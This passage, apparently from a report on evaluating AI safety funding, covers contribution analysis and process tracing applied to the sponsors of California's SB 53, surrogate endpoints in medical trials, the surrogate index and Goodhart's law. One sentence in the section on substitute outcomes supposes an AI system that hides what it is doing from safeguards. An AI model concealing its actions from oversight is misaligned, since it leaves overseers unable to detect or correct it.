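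A lottery for places would give the clearest evidence, but MATS's director doubts that it would be worthwhile. The mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and good mentors are harder to find than good applicants. A poor match would waste a mentor's time when there may be only a few years left before very powerful AI. The results would also take 6 to 18 months to arrive.

Those are good reasons not to draw names from the whole pool of applicants, but they don't apply to looking up past near-misses, which changes nobody's place and takes no mentor time. A much smaller lottery might also be acceptable. If a mentor couldn't choose between two people for their last place, they could let the programme pick one at random, and the evaluator would follow both. The risk to the mentor depends on how well selection scores predict later work, which MATS has begun to study. If mentors rarely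 found two candidates they would be equally happy to take, that would be some evidence that strong applicants are scarce.

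## Judging one organization's part in one result

A fellowship can compare its fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out, but a group that campaigns for a law has no similar comparison. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that formally backs a bill, often after proposing it or helping to draft it. A donor to one of these groups would want to know whether that group made a difference, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

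Evaluators often combine contribution analysis with process tracing to judge an organization's part in a result. In contribution analysis, they write down how the organization could have helped and test that account against rival explanations. Process tracing helps them decide how much each piece of evidence should change their minds.

### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, who had worked at the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, introduced contribution analysis in 1999. Nielsen and Lemire (2026) write in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* that Mayne at first wanted to make better use of the performance data that public bodies already collected. By 2008 Mayne was recommending it for evaluating programmes when an experiment is impractical. ILAC's brief from that year, *Contribution Analysis*, sets out the method in six steps.

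| Step | What the evaluator does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set out the problem | Chooses the result to explain, decides how much confidence is needed, and checks that the programme was big enough to matter | A specific question about cause and effect |
| 2. Develop a theory of change | Writes down how the programme should lead to the result, with the assumptions, risks and outside influences | An account that evidence could contradict |
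| 3. Gather existing evidence | Collects what people already know about the results, the assumptions and the outside influences | A first view of which links hold |
| 4. Assemble the contribution story | Makes the case that the programme helped, then attacks it | A draft story and a list of its weak points |
| 5. Seek more evidence | Runs interviews, surveys or case studies aimed at the weak points | Evidence on doubtful links and rival explanations |
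| 6. Revise the story | Rewrites it, and returns to step 4 if serious gaps remain | A better-supported claim, or a more modest one |

Mayne thought an evaluator could reasonably conclude that a programme had contributed to a result if four conditions held. The theory behind the programme must be plausible, and at least some of the main people involved must agree with it. The organization must have carried out its planned activities. There must be evidence that the expected chain of results occurred. The evaluator must also have examined other influences, and either shown that they made no significant contribution or acknowledged what they contributed.

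The condition about other influences is usually the hardest to meet. A group can have a sensible plan, lobby hard and see its bill become law, yet have made no difference because the bill would have passed anyway. In 2011, Mayne made the requirement stricter by listing the disproof of alternative explanations as a separate condition.

Like Weiss, Mayne lets evaluators rely on earlier research for part of the causal chain. An evaluator of a vaccination programme, for example, may only need to show that people received the vaccine. But an evaluator of a policy group has to follow the chain into decisions that the group doesn't control, where other people have the most influence.

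Contribution analysis is now popular, but people use the name for quite different things. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group found that its own evaluators had underused the method or applied it inconsistently. In 2025 it convened experienced practitioners to define good practice. The resulting paper, *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* (Ton, Delahais and colleagues, 2026), keeps Mayne's six steps but has evaluators go back and forth between them. Under this guidance, evaluators should first explain how the change happened, and only then ask what the programme added. They should also involve people with different views of the events, and keep revising the theory until it becomes an "explanation of change".

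Starting with the change is good advice, because an evaluator who starts with the grantee will tend to see its influence everywhere. Constantly revising the theory is riskier, because it can produce a theory that no evidence could refute. To guard against that, a funder could ask for dated versions of the theory and at least one prediction from the final version that the evaluator checked afterwards.

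### Process tracing

An evaluator who follows Mayne's steps collects evidence but gets little help in weighing it. For decades, political scientists have used process tracing to weigh evidence. For each piece, they ask how likely they would be to find it if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false.

A hoop test checks for evidence that should almost certainly exist if a claim is true. For example, a group that shaped a bill must have communicated with the bill's author, directly or through someone else, before the text was final. If the group didn't, the claim that it shaped the bill is very doubtful. Communication alone doesn't prove the claim, though, since plenty of groups write to legislators without changing anything.

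A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false, such as a dated memo in which the group proposed an unusual clause that later appeared almost word for word in the bill. Finding such a memo would strongly support the claim, but failing to find one would be much weaker evidence against it, because people often influence a bill through conversations that nobody writes down.

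Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, developed a version that puts numbers on these judgements, which they call contribution tracing. The evaluator starts with a probability that the claim is true and updates it using Bayes' rule. Suppose the starting probability is 0.3, and the evaluator finds a document that had a 0.6 chance of turning up if the claim is true and a 0.1 chance if it is false. The new probability is

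(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 0.72.

In a hypothetical set of 100 claims like this one, 30 are true and 70 are false. The document turns up for 18 of the true claims and 7 of the false ones. So if the document has turned up, the chance that the claim is true is 18 out of 25.

The same rule shows how the two kinds of test differ. The figures below are made up, and each row starts from a probability of 0.3.

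| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if false | Probability after finding it | Probability after looking and not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Document in the example | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

The last column is easy to neglect. An evaluator who looks for five documents, finds two and reports only those will make a weak claim look strong.

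These numbers are only as reliable as the judgements behind them. If the document in the example had a 0.3 chance of turning up even when the claim was false, the probability would be 0.46 instead of 0.72. A second, independent document that was equally strong evidence would raise the probability from 0.72 to 0.94, but a newspaper story that merely repeats the first document should leave it at about 0.72. Writing the figures down at least lets a sceptical funder see which ones to dispute.

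A probability of 0.72 means that the group probably helped, not that it deserves 72 percent of the credit.

### Did the sponsors help cause SB 53?

The sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. A funder should ask separately whether they helped the bill pass and whether they helped put the transparency duties in it, because the evidence on each question is different. Most plausibly, the groups suggested and defended the text, recruited supporters and answered objections, which would have made it easier for legislators to pass the bill and for Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

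The analyses that legislative staff wrote before SB 53's hearings give much of its history. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as it stood in April, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes it as it stood in July. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists the late changes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. He had also written SB 1047, a much tougher AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

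| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047, then commissions a report from a group of experts |
| March 2025 | SB 53 covers only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster |
| May 28 | The Senate passes it 37–0 |
| June 17 | The experts publish their final report |
| July 8 | Amendments add duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| July 16 | An Assembly committee adds outside audits, starting in 2030 |
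| September 5 | By now, amendments have removed the audits, excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million |
| September 8 | Anthropic endorses the bill |
| September 12–13 | The Assembly and then the Senate pass the final version |
| September 29 | Newsom signs it |

The sponsors carried out the activities in the theory. They were already backing the bill at the April hearing, and had signed a joint letter explaining why AI companies' employees needed more protection. The list of supporters grew from 16 names in April to more than 50 in September, including the state's labour federation and the University of California. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the final Senate vote, names the three groups as the bill's "source". The theory therefore passes a hoop test, since it would be odd for groups that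 had shaped the bill to be missing from the analysis, but a group could be named there without having changed the outcome.

On the day Newsom signed the bill, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credited a multi-year campaign led by Wiener and the three groups. This is very weak evidence, because a sponsor would probably say something similar whether or not it had mattered. If a sponsor that mattered had a 0.95 chance of making such a statement, and one that didn't had a 0.9 chance, the statement would raise the probability that this sponsor mattered from 0.3 to only 0.31.

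#### The 2024 veto

SB 53 was so modest largely because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. That bill would have created a state board for the most advanced models, required developers to be able to shut a model down, and based some fines on what a model cost to train. But Newsom also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", which gave Wiener a reason to try again with a narrower bill. SB 53 left out all three provisions.

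But if the sponsors' campaign began before 2025, the veto might be part of how their work led to the second bill, rather than a competing explanation for it. The blog Astral Codex Ten traces SB 1047 partly to a woman who worked out a pitch on the drive to Wiener's office and heard months later that he had taken it to heart. If advocates helped start SB 1047, they also indirectly helped cause the veto, the expert report and the second bill. A donor who paid for the early advocacy could reasonably count all of this among its effects, but one who first gave in 2025 would have to treat the veto and Newsom's promise to act as having already happened.

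#### The governor's expert report

The experts' final report is the strongest rival explanation for the law's content. The duties to publish safety plans and report incidents were added to the bill three weeks after the report appeared, and according to the July analysis, the bill was meant to implement the report's recommendations. The experts also wanted incident reporting to be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, and the amended bill made it mandatory for developers and voluntary for members of the public, which is a fairly distinctive match.

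Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, credited the experts, announcing that the amendments would codify their recommendations. An organization is usually more believable when it credits others than when it credits itself, but Encode also had a tactical reason, since Newsom would find it awkward to veto a bill based on his own experts' advice. Trade associations also quoted the experts' report when they argued against parts of the bill. A citation is therefore weaker evidence than the timing and the matching provisions.

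The report can't explain everything about the final law. The Senate had already passed the narrower bill unanimously, and both of that bill's original parts had also been in SB 1047. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the legislature removed third-party auditing, one of the experts' top recommendations. The final law also departed from their advice to protect contractors who report dangers.

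#### Companies

Company support came too late to explain the July amendments. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, in the week of the final votes. Its endorsement may have made Newsom more comfortable signing it. Anthropic may have influenced the bill earlier, though, since Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the company had provided technical assistance.

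Companies probably had more effect by objecting. According to the September analysis, the late amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue were exempted from the more detailed duties partly at the tech industry's request. The remaining requirements were also fairly easy for the big companies to accept. Anthropic wrote in its letter that it and many of its competitors already did most of what the bill required.

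#### Politicians' own reasons

Newsom and Wiener may have wanted an AI law whatever the sponsors did. Project Liberty, summarizing Politico's reporting, describes both as eager to declare victory on a landmark policy. The Times of San Diego (2025) said the law could set a precedent for Democratic AI regulation across the country, which would help a governor with national ambitions.

Transparency was also one of the AI policy ideas with the most consensus behind it, according to Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. New York's legislature passed a similar bill the same year, so such a bill could pass a legislature without California's veto or expert report. But an evaluator using New York as a comparison would have to check whether the same advocacy groups had campaigned there.

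### What a donor could conclude

The sponsors probably helped the bill pass. They backed it before the final expert report and before any large company did, and they had a broad coalition behind them by the end. But the legislature had also passed SB 1047, which failed because Newsom vetoed it. The sponsors' most valuable contribution would therefore have been helping to produce a bill he would sign, and there is little public evidence about whether they did.

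The case that they caused the transparency duties is weaker. Wiener had already worked on AI safety for two years, and would quite likely have used the experts' recommendations even without these sponsors. The groups may have persuaded Wiener to go further or move faster, or prevented deeper cuts in September. Or they may mostly have supported decisions other people had already made.

The late editing is the best place to look for an answer, but the people involved have said very little about it. Wiener's communications director said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had made particular edits, Wiener's staff said they couldn't answer. So advocates took part, but nobody outside the discussions knows what the advocates won or lost.

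In Mayne's terms, the theory is plausible and the sponsors did the work. The rest of the causal chain is only partly confirmed, and the evidence doesn't separate the sponsors' influence from everyone else's. At step 5, an evaluator should ask the sponsors for dated drafts and compare them with each version of the bill. The evaluator should also interview Newsom's staff, who know what he asked for, and lobbyists who opposed the bill. The lobbyists would be especially useful because they have little reason to exaggerate the sponsors' role.

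A donor to one of the groups would know even less. Nearly all the public evidence concerns the three together, and none of it shows what would have happened if one had not taken part. The donor could fairly call the group one of several probable contributors to the law, but could not fairly say that the donation produced it. Whether such a law lowers the risk of catastrophe is a separate question.

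### Why these studies often fall short

Practitioners rarely carry out the whole method. *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis* (Hopkins, 2021) draws on five advocacy evaluations by the consultancy Itad, and says the teams had not managed to carry out all six steps fully or in order. When they asked the audience at a 2019 UK Evaluation Society conference whether anyone had, nobody raised a hand.

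Skimping on step 5 is a serious fault because that is where evaluators properly test rival explanations. Doing the steps out of order matters much less, since Mayne expected evaluators to repeat them. Hopkins says evaluators rarely have the resources to examine more than a handful of rival explanations in depth. Important witnesses may also be unavailable. In one German study, Itad wanted a member of parliament to verify its findings, but coalition talks lasted throughout data collection, and the team had to weaken some of its conclusions.

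Hopkins still recommends the method, and argues that it can work on a limited budget if the question is narrow and carefully chosen. That seems right, since an evaluator could probably learn more by finding out who saved or removed one provision of SB 53 than by asking who caused the law. But calling a study "contribution analysis" doesn't make it rigorous. A funder can ask which rival explanations the evaluator investigated and what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

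Confirmation bias is a particular danger because the evaluator starts with a story in which the client's grantee helped. Hopkins warns that by step 5 everyone may be tired and drawn to the first draft. Itad's remedies include working backward from the outcome and assigning a different team member at each workshop to challenge biased claims.

Befani and Stedman-Bryce argue that explicit criteria for evidence reduce this bias. Such criteria probably do if the evaluator sets the probabilities before looking for evidence. Someone who has already found a helpful document can easily decide that it had a 0.6 chance of existing if the claim is true and only a 0.1 chance otherwise. It would be safer to have someone who doesn't know what the evaluator found choose those figures.

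Neither method normally shows how large a contribution was. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* says that process tracing cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. Ton, Mayne and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects* that funders often want to know the size anyway. They think that calling this impossible is not necessarily wrong, but they have explored ways to do it, and Ton later developed scores for ranking the importance of different causes. Such rankings are useful, but they don't show how much less likely the result would have been without the grant.

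Defenders of contribution analysis reply that asking for an effect size is often misguided. Mayne argued that when many factors combine, the question of how much of a result one programme caused may have no meaningful answer. Ton (2024), in *CDI@10*, wants contribution analysis to replace impact evaluation, and says it gave evaluators an alternative where statistical methods for estimating net effects had proved inappropriate. Mayne is right that credit can't always be divided, as with the founding of Apollo Research. But a donor deciding between a policy group and a testing organization still has to guess how much difference the money would make to each, and a study showing only that the policy group helped is of little use for that.

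How funders choose cases may be an even bigger problem. Contribution analysis starts from an outcome that has already happened, and funders naturally want to study their successes. Suppose a funder backs 20 campaigns, each with a 10 percent chance of success whether or not its grantee takes part. About two will succeed. Those grantees will have letters, meetings and grateful allies to show an evaluator, and they might look like contributors even though they made no difference.

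Hopkins replies that the outcome can also be a failure, a harmful change or no change. The method allows this, but someone still has to choose those cases. The UK Evaluation Society's *Quality of Evidence Rubrics* (2023) are meant for judging explanations of single cases, and offer no guidance on the quality of evidence across a portfolio. A funder could deal with part of the problem by choosing which campaigns to study before knowing how they will end.

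An evaluator's conclusion also depends on when the study takes place. In October 2024, a study of the advocacy for SB 1047 would have had to explain a failure, since the bill had been vetoed after industry organized against it. A year later, the same advocacy looked like groundwork for SB 53.

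## Checking whether an early indicator can stand in for the final outcome

Funders can rarely wait years to learn whether a campaign's early defeat contributed to a later success, so they have to use early indicators, which they can measure soon after a grant and use to predict a later result. An indicator becomes a surrogate when a funder judges the grant's effect by it instead of by the later result. Medical researchers have relied on surrogates for decades because finding out whether a treatment helps people live longer can take many years. They have learned that a measure can predict deaths very well and still be a poor way to judge whether a treatment prevents them.

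### The heart-drug trial

By the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die if they often had extra, irregular heartbeats. Drugs such as flecainide and encainide suppressed these beats, which was enough to win approval, according to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*. It seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to prevent deaths too.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose irregular beats subsided, about three-quarters of them. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch reports that over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or encainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 people treated. Forty-three patients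 on the drugs died of disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, compared with 16 on placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early.

The drugs would have looked successful to anyone who measured only irregular heartbeats. The trial did not establish how the drugs killed people. Irregular heartbeats may mainly be a sign of a damaged heart. If so, suppressing them would do little good, and the drugs must also have done harm in some other way.

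### What a surrogate has to show

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a valid surrogate would need. As Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making*, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main requirement is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, then

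P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

Once you know a patient's surrogate result (S), knowing whether they had the treatment should not change your estimate of their outcome (Y). The surrogate must also predict the outcome, so P(Y | S) must differ from P(Y). If irregular heartbeats had met both conditions, with fewer of them meaning a lower risk of death, the patients on the drugs in CAST would have died less often.

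The criterion is hard to apply because a small trial can easily miss a treatment effect that the surrogate doesn't capture. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, say that it remains important as a concept but has not led to convincing claims that any surrogate is valid. They recommend also looking across many randomized trials. Researchers estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the final outcome in each trial, then check across trials whether the first predicts the second. The result is reported as R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that is explained by effects on the surrogate, which ranges from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction).

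Breast cancer trials show why this second test matters. Some patients take drugs before surgery, and some of them have no cancer left when surgeons operate. In 12 trials with nearly 12,000 patients, these patients died or had their cancer return or progress less than half as often as the others. But across the same trials, a drug's effect on how many patients had no cancer left at surgery barely predicted its effect on long-term results (R² = 0.03).

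Buyse and colleagues give several explanations for gaps like this. Patients with milder disease are more likely to clear the cancer and also more likely to survive, whatever drug they take. A drug can also have lethal side effects that the surrogate does not capture. And doctors may give more aggressive treatment to patients whose cancer has not cleared, which can improve their survival despite the poor early result. AI safety funders could create the same problem by giving extra help to grantees with bad early scores. The scores would then predict later results less well, even if they measured something important.

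Some surrogates pass this check. In trials of drugs for one type of early breast cancer, a drug's effect on how long patients lived without a relapse predicted its effect on how long they lived overall, with an R² of 0.85 after the researchers excluded one unusual trial. Using that surrogate could roughly halve the wait for results, because it takes about six years for 20 percent of these patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20 percent to die.

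Early indicators fail this check more often than they pass it. Healio's *Surrogate endpoints may not predict OS in oncology clinical trials* (2015) describes a review by Vinay Prasad and colleagues of 65 published correlations between surrogates (early indicators used in place of the final outcome) and survival in cancer. Just over half were 0.7 or lower, so the surrogate accounted for less than half of the variation. Only 15 were at least 0.85. For colorectal cancer, *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* examined 12 surrogates and found consistently strong evidence for one. Researchers presumably test the surrogates they consider promising, so an indicator a funder chooses because it is easy to count will probably do worse.

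A surrogate can also stop predicting the final outcome. Across ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease worsened predicted its effect on survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments had become available for patients whose disease had worsened, so an early advantage made less difference to survival. AI safety is changing much faster than colorectal cancer treatment, so funders should expect their indicators to become less predictive too.

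### The surrogate paradox

CAST is often cited as an example of the surrogate paradox, a term from *Criteria for surrogate end points*. In this paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that this can happen even if improving the surrogate improves the outcome on average.

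Suppose there are 100 AI companies, 80 careful and 20 reckless. The careful companies already test enough, so extra safety tests there prevent no accidents. Every ten extra tests at the reckless companies prevent one accident. A grant then creates attractive jobs for testers at careful companies. Each careful company runs five more tests, while each reckless company loses staff and runs two fewer.

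The total number of tests rises by 360. Averaged over all 100 companies, one more test prevents 0.02 accidents, so a funder would predict about seven fewer accidents. Instead there are four more, because the reckless companies run 40 fewer tests and the added tests at the other companies prevent no accidents.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions, proposed by Tyler VanderWeele, for spotting this danger. A funder could ask them about a fellowship that it judges by how many safety papers its alumni publish:

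- Might the programme do harm by another route, for example by teaching skills that alumni use to speed up AI progress?
- Might papers and useful work go together only because talented people produce both?
- Might the programme increase publishing mainly among people whose papers nobody uses?

If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", the indicator is safer to use, but this is still a judgement, not a test.

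Complete reversals, where short-term and long-term effects point in opposite directions, may be fairly rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, which constantly test product changes on random groups of users. Most of the experts did not think reversals happened often. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95 percent of the time.

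But these companies mostly compared early and late versions of the same measure, such as how often people used the product. Reversals were more common when a change affected the quality of content. Facebook turned off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. AI safety funders care more about quality than quantity, so they have more reason to worry about reversals than the Netflix figure alone suggests.

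### Combining several early results

Researchers can combine several surrogates to avoid depending on one. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for doing this with two datasets. The first comes from an experiment too recent to show long-term results. The second covers other people whose early and long-term results are both known.

The researchers use the second set to predict the long-term outcome from the early results and from people's characteristics beforehand. The prediction, called the surrogate index, is

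μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

the average outcome Y among people with early results s and characteristics x. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. The average among treated people minus the average among untreated people is the estimated long-term effect.

This gives the right answer under three assumptions. In the table below, ⊥ means "is independent of", G is the dataset a person belongs to, and Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's outcomes with and without the treatment.

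| Assumption | In symbols | What it requires of a job-training programme |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded treatment | W ⊥ Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1), given X | Among people with similar backgrounds, who gets the training is unrelated to their prospects |
| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y, given S and X | The training affects later work only through the early results |
| Comparability | G ⊥ Y, given S and X | The same early results lead to the same later work in both sets of data |

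A lottery can guarantee the first assumption but not the other two. Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. An experiment in Riverside County had randomly assigned 5,445 people and followed them for nine years. It found that the programme raised the share employed in an average quarter by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict them with an index built from data on 13,725 people at three other sites.

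With the first six quarters of data, the index gave an effect of 6.1 points. Assuming that the early effect would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's benefits faded. With only one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points, which was far too low.

The result is impressive, but the test was easier than it looks because the nine-year average included the first six quarters, which the researchers already had. The comparability assumption also failed, since the long-run employment rate in Riverside was about one percentage point lower than among people elsewhere with the same early results. This may have had little effect on the estimate, because a gap that is the same for treated and untreated people disappears when you subtract one group's average from the other's.

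The result depended heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the six quarters of data were consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Without comparability, the range was from a 7.6-point fall to a 19.4-point rise. Other attempts to predict long-term effects from non-experimental data have gone worse. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which such methods were often wrong, sometimes even about whether the effect was a gain or a loss.

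Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a library of indices that have matched measured long-term effects. A funder of job training could then look up which early results to trust. But nobody can build such an index for AI catastrophe, so the library would not help funders worried about that risk.

### No catastrophes to learn from

Suppose a funder collects ten years of data on 100 AI safety organizations, including their staff, tests and publications, and uses it to try to predict catastrophe. No catastrophe has happened, so the outcome is 0 for every organization. The best-fitting prediction is therefore 0 whatever the indicators are, and the estimated effect of any grant is also 0, whether the grant reduced risk, had no effect or increased risk.

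This zero only means that the outcome never varied, so it is not evidence that grants make no difference. A catastrophe would not make the effect of grants much easier to measure, because the outcome would change to 1 for all 100 organizations at once.

The other tests cannot be run either, because Prentice's criterion requires knowing how the chance of the outcome varies with the surrogate, and comparing trials requires measured effects on the outcome. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the surrogate paradox. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not lower the surrogate at any point in its range, and it must not worsen the outcome among cases with the same surrogate value. A funder with a good comparison group could check the second condition for an AI safety indicator, but checking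 the other two requires data on catastrophes.

Because AI catastrophe doesn't vary in the available data, a funder could substitute a measure that does, such as small AI accidents, disasters in other industries like aviation, or experts' estimates of the risk. These can be informative, but using small accidents assumes that whatever prevents them also prevents large ones. A safeguard might stop everyday misuse but not an AI system that hides what it is doing. Using disasters in other industries assumes that AI resembles those industries in the relevant ways. Experts' estimates are themselves early indicators, and nobody can validate them against catastrophe either.

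No indicator can be validated against the final outcome, but some have much better arguments behind them than others. Medical regulators sometimes act on such arguments too. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts the disappearance of breast cancer before surgery as reasonably likely to predict long-term benefit, and will give a drug accelerated approval on that basis. It still wants evidence of the long-term benefit before granting full approval. AI safety funders can also act on a well-argued indicator, but they can never get the later evidence that would confirm it.

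### Validating one link at a time

A funder can check an early indicator against the next result it can observe. For a fellowship, it might check whether scores on a skills test at the end of the course predict who has a safety job 18 months later, and whether having such a job predicts producing research that other people use after three years.

The funder needs to know whether programmes that raise test scores also raise the number of people in safety jobs. A correlation between fellows' scores and their job outcomes wouldn't show this, since talented people would do well on both. For each programme, a near-miss comparison would estimate the effects on scores and on jobs. The funder could then check whether programmes with larger effects on scores also have larger effects on jobs. Rejected applicants would have to take the test as well.

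Even if all 17 of the programmes audited in 2026 took part, the estimate would be imprecise. The later colorectal cancer analysis had 22 trials and 16,762 patients, and the true R² could still plausibly have been anywhere from 0.24 to 0.68. Sigerson and colleagues say that few online platforms have enough long experiments to learn good surrogates this way, although the larger platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year.

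Their participants had more practical advice for anyone without such data. They found it hard to find a better indicator than a short-term measure of the result they cared about, and they distrusted complicated indices that nobody could explain. A funder who wants people to be doing safety research in three years could therefore start by counting how many are doing it after six months, and should be able to say why any more elaborate score would be better.

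#### What a chain of checks can support

An early indicator can be a poor predictor of the final outcome when several links separate them, even if each link is fairly strong. Suppose programmes' effects on test scores have a correlation of 0.7 with their effects on jobs, and their effects on jobs have a correlation of 0.7 with their effects on useful research. If scores affect research only through jobs, and both relationships are linear, the correlation between effects on scores and effects on research is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A third link of the same strength would reduce the correlation to 0.34, so effects on scores would explain only 12 percent of the variation in effects on the final outcome.

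If scores and research are also related in other ways, the two correlations hardly restrict the answer. The correlation between the ends can lie anywhere in the range

0.7 × 0.7 ± √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 ± 0.51,

which runs from just below zero to 1. Two respectable links are therefore consistent with no overall relationship at all. As soon as a funder has data on research, it should compare scores with research directly instead of relying on the two separate checks.

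Successful checks support a claim about the last result the funder can observe. For the testing nonprofit, that result might be that developers' safeguards now stop more skilled attackers. The funder could then prefer this nonprofit to another group whose tests led to smaller improvements in the same safeguards. But the funder still could not say how much the chance of catastrophe had fallen. It also could not use the checks alone to compare the nonprofit with a policy group, because that comparison depends on how much a stronger safeguard and a new law each reduce the risk.

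Failed checks can be just as useful. If a reasonably large study finds that raising test scores does not lead to more safety jobs, the funder no longer has reason to expect higher scores to lead to better research through those jobs. It can stop using the scores for that purpose without observing the final outcome.

### When people are rewarded for the indicator

All these checks assume that the relationship between an indicator and later results stays the same, but rewarding people for the indicator can change it. In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone tries to use it for control, which is now called Goodhart's law. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed what is now called Campbell's law: the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it,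 and the more it distorts the work it was meant to monitor.

Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were probably more likely to buy something. An advertiser who then judges new advertisements by clicks will favour clickbait, which gets clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. In terms of the surrogate index, the old data are no longer comparable with the new.

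A fellowship whose funding depends on its placement rate could raise that rate without lying or adding anyone to the field. It could admit people who were about to get safety jobs anyway, count more jobs as safety jobs, or push fellows to accept the first offer they get.

Organizations that a funder picks for their high scores will also tend to do worse work than their scores suggest, even if nobody changes their behaviour. If the indicator's correlation with the quality of an organization's work is 0.5, an organization that scores two standard deviations above average will, on average, be only one standard deviation above average in quality. The rest of its high score comes from luck or from things the funder doesn't care about.

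Using several indicators helps because it is harder to raise them all without doing better work. Athey and colleagues note that using several tests in schools can reduce "teaching to the test". But grantees will eventually learn any fixed formula, so a funder should repeat the validation after it starts rewarding an indicator and check whether the indicator's relationship to the final outcome has changed.

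A funder could also examine a random sample of grants in much more depth, without telling grantees beforehand which grants it will choose. The exercise with hidden dangerous behaviours would be a good check for the testing nonprofit. The nonprofit couldn't learn the answers in advance, so the easiest way to raise its score would be to get better at finding dangers.

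## Which early indicators have predicted later results

Fellowships and foundations score applications and proposals to predict who will do good work and which research will matter. In other fields, researchers have followed people and grants long enough to check such predictions. They have also compared safety surveys with injuries, and ratings of countries' pandemic readiness with deaths from COVID-19. These checks give funders a rough idea of how far to trust similar indicators in AI safety.

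### Choosing people

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) brings together decades of research on how well hiring methods predict job performance. Its estimates are mostly lower than the ones psychologists had used since 1998, largely because of how earlier researchers corrected for range restriction. A study that follows only the people an employer hired leaves out the weakest candidates, so the hiring test looks less useful than it was for the whole pool. Earlier researchers made large corrections for this in many studies that needed little or none.

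| Method | Correlation with job performance, 1998 estimate | 2023 estimate | How often the higher scorer of two would do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The last column converts each 2023 correlation, r, into a probability using ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. A coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time.

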